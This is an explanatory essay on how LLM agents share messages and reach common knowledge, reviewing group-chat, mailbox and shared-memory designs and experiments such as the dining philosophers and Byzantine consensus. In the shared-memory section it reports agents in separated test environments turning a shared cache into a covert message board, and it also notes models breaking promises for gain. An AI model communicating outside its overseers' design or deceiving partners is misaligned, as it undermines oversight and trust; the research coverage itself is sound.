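- **Uptake.** Each agent takes in the message, believes it and uses it.

### When a message reaches its recipient

Group chat comes closest to a public announcement. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building groups of agents, a central orchestrator sends each agent's reply to all the other agents before picking the next speaker. Each agent has its own copy of the conversation, which the orchestrator updates before each turn.

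Because the agents speak one at a time, a pass through the group differs from a round of the puzzle, in which everyone answers at once. Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy, Carol is clean, and they answer the father in that order. Alice says "I don't know". Bob now knows that he is muddy, because otherwise Alice would have seen no mud and known that she was muddy. He says "I know". Carol can then infer that she is clean, because Bob could not have known if he had seen mud on her. But Alice never learns that she is muddy, because Bob and Carol would have given the same answers if she had been clean. If all three had answered at once, she would have known in round 2.

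The framework also has simultaneous rounds, which Microsoft calls supersteps. In each one, all the agents with a message waiting run at the same time, and none moves on until all have finished. The program holds any messages they send until the next superstep, so no agent sees another's answer before giving its own. It delivers messages only along the connections the designer set up, so a message reaches every other agent only if its sender is connected to all of them.

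Other systems use mailboxes, such as the teams of coding agents that Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes, in which each agent has a mailbox file. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's file, whether or not the recipient has read it. In auto mode, which spares the user permission prompts, a classifier first reviews every message, and blocked messages never arrive.

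An older description on alexop.dev lists a broadcast function that reaches all teammates at once. The October 2026 documentation instead tells users to send one message per recipient. Bob then can't tell from his mailbox whether Carol got the same text, or any text. A send-to-all function would give everyone the same text, but teammates could still read it at different times.

A Claude Code session reads messages from other sessions between tool calls (actions such as running a command), according to the third-party guide claudefa.st. An agent may therefore finish an action before it sees a message telling it to stop. Anthropic says the receiving session can also hold a message until the user approves it, or drop it. In GitHub's toolkit for its Copilot agent, the developer chooses whether a message to a busy agent joins the current turn or waits until the turn ends.

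A shared message pool, or blackboard, is a common store where agents post messages for each other. Shared memory works the same way but may also hold files or intermediate results. In both, an agent sees an entry only when it checks the store. If agents can overwrite entries, what an agent sees also depends on when it checks. In one run described in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, an agent saved the number 52 under the name "eighth_term", and another agent replaced it with 77 five seconds later. The first agent then read its entry back and found 77.

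| | Group chat | Mailboxes in Claude Code teams | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | Yes | Only if the sender repeats the text exactly | Only if nobody changes the entry |
| Certain delivery | Yes, while the program runs | No, a classifier may block the message | No, an agent may never look |
| Delivery before action | Yes | No | No |
| Common knowledge of the guarantees | Only if the agents' instructions supply it | Guarantees missing | Guarantees missing |
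| Uptake | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Even group chat usually lacks the fourth item. In one of Microsoft's examples, the instructions tell a "Researcher" to gather concise facts and a "Writer" to write clear answers, but they don't tell either agent that the other sees the whole conversation. The agents may guess this from the transcript. If they don't, they are like the children with secret microphones, who all heard the father's whispers without knowing that the others had.

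### In the input but not in use

An agent can have a message in its input and still not use it. It can also lose the message. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program may cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary that leaves the message out. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) calls the loss of evidence that still matters *context amnesia*. Agents with separate histories may lose the same message at different times.

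Agents may also have good reason to disregard a message. Claude Code labels messages between teammates as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. According to Anthropic, in auto mode it treats a teammate's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. If the lead agent tells everyone "the user has approved the deletion", they all get the message, but it does not count as approval. This protection is sensible, but it prevents the channel from making the approval common knowledge.

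Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, tested whether groups use facts that only one member has. In one version, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. West City lies across a bridge and East Town lies beyond a tunnel. A mudslide has blocked the driveway to North Hill, but there are also walking trails. All four agents get these facts and several others, and each gets one fact of its own:

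- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The truck has reported a fire that is blocking all traffic.

The first two facts together rule out West City, and the last two rule out East Town. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge that they should walk up North Hill, but none can work it out alone. They talk for 15 rounds, and each message goes to every agent. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 agents that chose correctly, averaged over three versions with different right answers.

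| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has one fact of its own | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| Every agent has all the facts | 43.3% | 68.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasize that groups with divided facts chose correctly less often after talking (20.0%) than single agents with all the facts (43.3%). Groups that had all the facts and also talked did better still (68.9%). Both kinds of group had the same channel and number of rounds, so the groups with divided facts must have failed to share those facts or failed to use them. Li and colleagues found that the agents, like people, tended to favor information that everybody already had. Sharing everything would not have been enough, though, since more than half of the single agents with all the facts still chose wrongly.

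Human groups did no better. In 24 groups of four, 19.8% of people chose correctly before a 15-minute online chat and 15.6% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All six language models in the study did worse when the facts were divided among a group than when one agent had them all. Agents prompted to cooperate sought agreement too readily, while those prompted to contradict each other were right more often but agreed less.

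These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test is also harder than the muddy children puzzle in one respect, because Li and colleagues did not tell the agents that their facts differed. Each child knows what the others cannot see, whereas an agent that thinks everyone has the same facts has little reason to repeat them.

### Shared memory without common knowledge

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, published in November 2026, agents shared information although nobody had told them that other agents existed. Each run had four agents, two of which each held half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838. Both had to submit the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1,326, but neither had the other's number. They could save and read notes in a store,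 which the instructions described as a way to avoid repeating work.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the test from a written description. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, they never succeeded.

The result depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs with the instruction, but in only one run without it. All of them looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the instruction they never listed its contents again after their partner had written something. They also wrote less, saving their half of the calculation in 28 runs instead of 50. In these runs, every agent had to finish a step before any agent could start the next, so making agents wait for each other does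 not by itself make them read each other's entries.

Other models mostly failed because their agents did not write to the store. Claude Sonnet 5 agents saved their half of the calculation in 9 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in none of 100. But when the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, Sonnet succeeded in 48 of 50 runs and Gemini in all 50. Agents that looked in the store reliably read each other's entries in this simple task. Across all the models, when a list of entries included one by another agent, an agent read such an entry in 493 of 501 runs.

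This success required no common knowledge, because each agent needed only its partner's number and lost nothing if the partner failed. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results about as often in private stores as in shared ones, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. Of the 381 agents that needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning, and none of these were GPT-6 Astra agents. The task did not test whether the agents could act together at the same moment.

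Agents can also turn shared storage into a channel that nobody planned. The study cites a METR investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's test environments, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, used a shared software cache as a message board. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board.

### What would close the gaps

A designer could come close to the father's announcement by combining three things:

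1. **An append-only log.** Agents can add entries but cannot change or remove them, so everyone who reads entry 12 reads the same text.
2. **A barrier on reading.** The program puts the log up to entry 12 into every agent's input, and carries out no further actions until all the agents have processed it. This prevents what He and Yu call *stale evidence*, where an agent reasons from an outdated part of the log.
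3. **Shared instructions.** Every agent's instructions describe the log and the barrier, and state that all the agents are bound by them and have the same instructions.

Hellerstein (2026), in *On the Complexity of Determinations*, proves that such an arrangement can produce common knowledge. His *synchronization point* consists of one event for each agent, such as reading entry 12, and must meet two conditions. First, none of these events may be a causal consequence of another, so that together they mark a consistent stage in the group's history. Second, the choices still open to the group must be the same from every agent's point of view. If the agents have common knowledge that both conditions hold, they also have common knowledge of which choices remain at each synchronization point. The second condition ensures that every agent knows which choices remain, and because that condition is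 common knowledge, every agent also knows that every agent knows this, and so on.

As with the father's announcement, the agents must already have common knowledge about the channel, which is why the shared instructions matter. In Claude Code teams, every teammate loads the same project instructions at the start, so these could include the channel's rules and a statement that everyone has them. A rule that the user gives only to the lead agent would not become common knowledge, because teammates don't receive the lead's earlier conversation.

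A group may need more than one synchronization point if its decisions build on each other. In Hellerstein's example, a system that collects proposals and chooses one must close the list before it can pick a winner, so it makes two decisions in sequence. Decisions that don't affect each other can share a layer, and a group never needs more than one synchronization point per layer. It needs one for every layer if each layer contains a decision that depends on another agent's decision in the layer before. The number therefore depends on how the decisions are linked, not on how many agents there are.

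The barrier also has a drawback, since one stalled agent holds up all the others. The program could drop that agent after a time limit, but it would have to announce this in the log, or the others would assume that everybody was still taking part.

The program can check that a message is in an agent's input, but not that the agent will act on it. It could ask each agent to restate the key point, such as the time of a joint action, and open the barrier only if all the answers match. If all the agents know this rule, they can infer from its opening that everyone answered correctly, so they would not need an endless chain of acknowledgements. An agent could still restate the time and then do something else, so for a simultaneous action the program should collect the agents' actions and carry them out together.

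### Agreeing on meaning

Times and numbers are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell whether two agents have understood a longer text in the same way. He and Yu propose that agents share an identical evidence log but may word their beliefs differently, as long as a checking program finds the meanings close enough. Each belief links to the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it, so if one turns out to be false, the system can find and repair whatever depends on it. He and Yu report only preliminary simulations and acknowledge that the checker can make mistakes.

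If agents accept close meanings, the problem of the sailboat's mast returns, because small differences can add up with each level of "Alice thinks Bob thinks". If even a small difference would spoil a joint action, the agents should copy the critical detail exactly from the log.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a drift in meaning that is another reason to do this. Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary language, so a program cannot simply check their messages against a fixed format, and the same input can lead to different outputs. Whenever one agent passes on another's message in its own words, the meaning may change. If all the agents read the original, they can still interpret it differently, but they avoid the changes caused by retelling.

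In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song and colleagues propose a way to measure how close a group comes to common knowledge. Their agents must work out the color of a key and unlock a door at the same time, using a transcript that everyone can see. The group has approximate common knowledge if three conditions hold:

- The agents agree about the color and about what the others believe.
- They have acknowledged this to each other.
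- Nobody has changed their mind about it for three turns.

Song and colleagues predict agreement of at least 0.9 when prompts ask agents to state what the others believe and to acknowledge it, though they report no experiment. Their conditions also cover only the first levels of "everyone knows", so a group could meet them without having common knowledge. But if it is common knowledge that every agent reads and believes the whole transcript before acting, a single message stating the color is enough for every level. The acknowledgements would then be useful mainly for checking that each agent has taken in the message.

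## Experiments on rounds of messages before agents act

Agents who read and understand each other's messages can still choose actions that clash. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, groups of language-model agents exchanged rounds of messages before they had to act or answer. Unlike the muddy children, who use their rounds to find out a fact, the agents in most of these experiments already knew the relevant facts and had to settle on one of several plans, any of which would have worked.

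### Five agents and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, posed by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965, is a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each waits forever for the right one, a situation called deadlock.

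In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) filled all five seats with copies of the same language model. At each of up to 30 steps, the copies simultaneously chose to take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what they held, or wait. Each copy saw only what it was holding and whether its two forks were free. The first table shows how often groups deadlocked when they could not send messages.

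| Model in all five seats | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |

The bottom three models clearly do worse than random play. GPT-5.2 may not, since its interval overlaps with that of random play. Copies that see the same thing and reason the same way tend to make the same choice, while random players sometimes choose differently by chance. In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, each decided that a "consistent order" would help and reached for its right fork, which caused the deadlock they were all trying to avoid.

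Two other results fit this explanation. With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10.0%, since ten agents are less likely than five to all end up holding exactly one fork. When the five philosophers chose one after another, each seeing the forks as the previous one had left them, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked. Claude and Grok still deadlocked in 60% and 25% of episodes, mainly because they waited too often; Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count an episode as deadlocked if nobody makes progress for long enough.

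### One round, three rounds, five rounds

The model that failed most often, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then played with different numbers of message rounds and with different instructions.

| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.14 |
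| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.53 |
| No messages, fork-ordering rule | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.73 |
| No messages, advice to wait sometimes | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% | 0.28 |
| No messages, advice to predict neighbours | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.59 |

One round of messages changed the result by only one episode in thirty, which is too few to count as a measurable effect. Three rounds removed the deadlocks, but nobody tested two. The results for three and five rounds also differed by only one episode, so they do not show that more messages do harm.

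The number of rounds here measures how long the agents take to break a tie, not how long common knowledge takes to form. Suppose all five philosophers announce "I will take my left fork", and everyone hears everyone. After that one round, their intentions can be common knowledge, and if so, it is also common knowledge that they are heading for a deadlock. They still lack a compatible plan, because they all wrote their messages at the same moment and none could take the others' into account. A second round lets them revise, but if they all switch to the right fork, they clash again. This continues until somebody's revision differs from the rest. The puzzle with k muddy children provably takes k rounds, but no theorem fixes the number here at three.

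The messages were not fully public either. The paper calls the channel a broadcast, but according to its published prompts, each philosopher reads only the messages of its two neighbours. The group avoided deadlock anyway. It could do this without common knowledge, as long as the philosophers didn't each hold one fork at the same time.

The conditions also differ in when agents talk and what the prompt asks them. In the one-round version, an agent writes its message and chooses its action in the same reply, so its neighbours don't see the message until their next action. In the longer versions, the agents finish talking before anybody acts, and the prompt asks each of them what it intends to do and what it would like its neighbours to do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from talking first or being asked for a plan, rather than from the number of rounds. Testing a single round of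 plans before each action would help separate these explanations. Seeing more of the past did not help. With no messages, Gemini still deadlocked in 85% of episodes when given a record of the last three steps, and in 90% when given the last five.

Agents can also rely on an announcement only if its author sticks to it. The agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If they do so independently of one another, both of a philosopher's neighbours will stick to their announcements only about 58% of the time. This was no obstacle here, because agents can break a tie whether or not they keep their promises, but it would matter a great deal for the two generals. The philosophers also had nothing to gain from breaking their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when they have something to gain.

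### A rule in place of the rounds

Without any messages, the fork-ordering rule did as well as three rounds of discussion. Under the rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first, odd-numbered ones take their left fork first, and anyone whose first fork is gone waits. Some neighbours therefore reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it waits with none, so the five can never all hold exactly one fork at once.

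Hasan and BusiReddyGari put this rule into every agent's instructions. The agents ate exactly 22 meals in total in each of the 20 episodes, which suggests that they always followed the rule. Three rounds of messages produced about a quarter fewer meals and required four to five times as many calls to the model. But the rule was less fair, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that everybody eats equally often, compared with 0.69 for three rounds.

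An agent that follows the rule doesn't have to work out what the others know, just like the general with orders to attack when a message arrives. But the designer has to foresee the problem and give each agent a number.

If the agents had no numbers, they could create them in one round, provided they already agreed on what to do with the messages. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) recounts a proof that identical agents who use no randomness cannot reliably choose different actions, however well they reason. But if each agent broadcasts a random number and all apply the same fixed ordering, they break the tie as soon as their numbers differ. Five agents who each pick a number from 1 to 1,000 will all pick different ones 99% of the time. The philosopher with the lowest number could then hold back while the others reach for their forks.

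### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a channel much closer to a public announcement. Between 4 and 16 agents each start with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends a proposal and a short justification to all the others. Every message arrives on time, and the prompts tell the agents that everybody sees every message. The agents then vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two-thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. Agreement is *valid* if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

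Even when every agent was honest, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs hit the time limit rather than settling on a wrong number. The margin of error is hard to judge because the paper reports 600 runs in total but also 25 per configuration, which would make 300.

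If all the agents are honest, a rule such as "take the lowest first proposal" would settle the choice in one round. Suppose that four agents announce starting numbers of 31, 7, 44 and 18. They all see the same list, so they all pick 7, and in the second round they can propose it and vote to stop. If the rule is common knowledge, each agent also knows what the others will pick before they say so. "Take the highest" would work equally well, but the rules don't help if some agents take the lowest and others the highest. "Take the average" would also produce agreement, though usually on a number that nobody started with.

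The prompts contained no such rule. They told each honest agent to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help. That instruction is little use in the first round, because a handful of random numbers rarely includes a majority. In most runs, the agents did not find a convention that a designer could have written in one sentence, even though they had up to fifty rounds on a nearly ideal channel.

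### Saboteurs, real and imagined

Berdoz and colleagues also varied what they told the agents about each other. When the prompt warned that there might be Byzantine agents, honest groups of Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs. Without the warning, they did so in 75.4% of runs and took half the time. The paper describes the second prompt as leaving out any reference to Byzantine agents, but that prompt tells the agents that there are none and that they should trust each other, so the experiment compares a warning with an assurance. As in the muddy children puzzle, doubt about the others did harm even though they were all behaving correctly.

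Real Byzantine agents had a larger effect, and adding just one to a group of eight honest agents was enough to make agreement collapse. Again, the group usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. The voting rule helps explain this. If four Byzantine agents keep voting to continue, the eight honest agents make up exactly two-thirds of the group, so the group can stop only if all eight vote to stop.

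These Byzantine agents could lie but had to send everyone the same message, so the rule "take the lowest first proposal" would still lead all the honest agents to the same number. However, a Byzantine agent might have made up that number, which the experiment counts as a failure. No fixed rule can exclude this, because a Byzantine agent can invent a starting number and then behave exactly like an honest agent who started with it.

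### Adding a classical algorithm

Anand and Pappas tested whether a method from the older theory of fault-tolerant systems could repair such groups. In their version, 15 honest agents run on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. After a fixed number of rounds, they must all hold the same value from 0 to 50, which need not be one that any agent started with. Before an agent sees the others' proposals, a program sorts them and deletes a set number from each end. In one test it always deleted the six lowest and six highest, however many Byzantine agents there were.

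| Runs that ended in agreement | No Byzantine agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With the filter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Longer discussions did not have this effect. With two Byzantine agents and no filter, the group agreed in 4 of 10 runs after 10 rounds, 7 of 10 after 20, and 2 of 10 after 30. With six Byzantine agents, it never agreed at any of these lengths. Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, but enough to show that the filter made a large difference and that extra rounds had no consistent effect.

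The first column is the most informative because the filter had no Byzantine agents to remove there. The filter removes six proposals from each end of the range, so an honest agent in a group of 15 sees only two or three from the middle. These are nearly the same for every agent, which leaves little to disagree about. The filter thus partly serves as a shared rule, and it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning because a program applies it.

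The filter's success against Byzantine agents has limited generality because those agents were told to push towards 0 or 50, the kind of extreme values the filter deletes, and did not know the filter existed. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary who stays within the honest range could evade it. The filter also made little difference on a network where agents heard only from their neighbours, because the unfiltered groups already did well. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) develops filters of the same family for such networks. In its method, each receiver judges how much confidence a message deserves, so a Byzantine agent cannot gain influence by declaring itself certain.

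When the task is to agree on a number, the program that sorts the proposals could pick the middle one, and the group would not need to deliberate. Anand and Pappas name plans and structured decisions, which are harder to sort, as the next step.

### Larger and newer models

Llama-3.2-3B and the two Qwen3 models are small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Larger models did better on an easier task in 2025. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 honest agents on networks where each could write only to its neighbours, and asked them all to choose the same value, 0 or 1. The agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller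 model, succeeded in 69%.

Choosing between two values is much easier than choosing among fifty-one, so model size is not the only difference from the Qwen3 experiment. Group size also mattered, as Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing with 100 agents. In the transcripts, Grötschla and colleagues found groups that agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and agents that assumed a strategy from the start and never told their neighbours.

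The same models did worse when neighbours had to choose *different* values. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of these problems. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found the same asymmetry between pairs of agents who could not communicate but knew they ran on the same model. Many small models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but several did almost as badly as possible when both gained by choosing different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in most of the two-player games, but were not tested on the versions with four to six agents because of the cost.

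Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, ran the dining philosophers problem again with newer models, which took turns in random order and sent no messages. Over 30 episodes each, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked 10% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% and GPT-5.4 53%. The rules differ from those of *DPBench*, so these rates do not show whether the models have improved. A low deadlock rate also does not necessarily mean that agents coordinated well, since groups of Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes even though none of the agents ever ate.

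More realistic tasks can take more rounds. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026), five agents planned a software architecture until their views were close enough by a numerical measure. This took 9 rounds with GPT-5.4-Mini, 11 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rule such as "adopt the first agent's plan" would have needed only one round, but the first plan may not be the best, and further rounds may improve the plan as well as produce agreement. None of these studies repeats the comparison of one, three and five rounds with a leading model of late 2026.

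### When nobody has fixed the rule

Agents from different developers may meet without any shared instructions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal himself.

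Bob reliably sees the light, but he doesn't know what it means. If he is equally likely to read it either way, the pair's expected score from using the light is 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated it as the natural signal for dog. Agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but after being told this it did so only 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

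Conversation does not always reveal such a mismatch. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents each see half the squares of a maze and have up to 50 turns to agree on a route. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves. In one pair, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same square. Much of the loss disappeared when a stronger model wrote the opening turns before handing over to a weaker one. *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which agents defuse bombs, found a similar gap. One agent with all the information solved 90% of the cases, while a team of three solved 41%. Communication accounted for about 60% of the teams' losses, and with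 some models the main reason was that the team never established a shared code.

Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same written principles for coordinating, not tied to any particular task. Given these principles in their prompts, agents running on different models consistently removed the wall and collected the safe 5 points. The principles are weaker than a fork-ordering rule, because they tell agents to avoid arbitrary conventions but cannot supply one. In the tests of *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents with such principles never committed to an action, because every available plan relied on an arbitrary convention. Predicting each other did not help identical agents in those tests either, because each prediction only reproduced the predictor's own indecision. The advice to predict neighbours did work for the philosophers, but that prompt also suggested waiting if everybody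 seemed likely to reach for a fork at once, which is already part of a rule.
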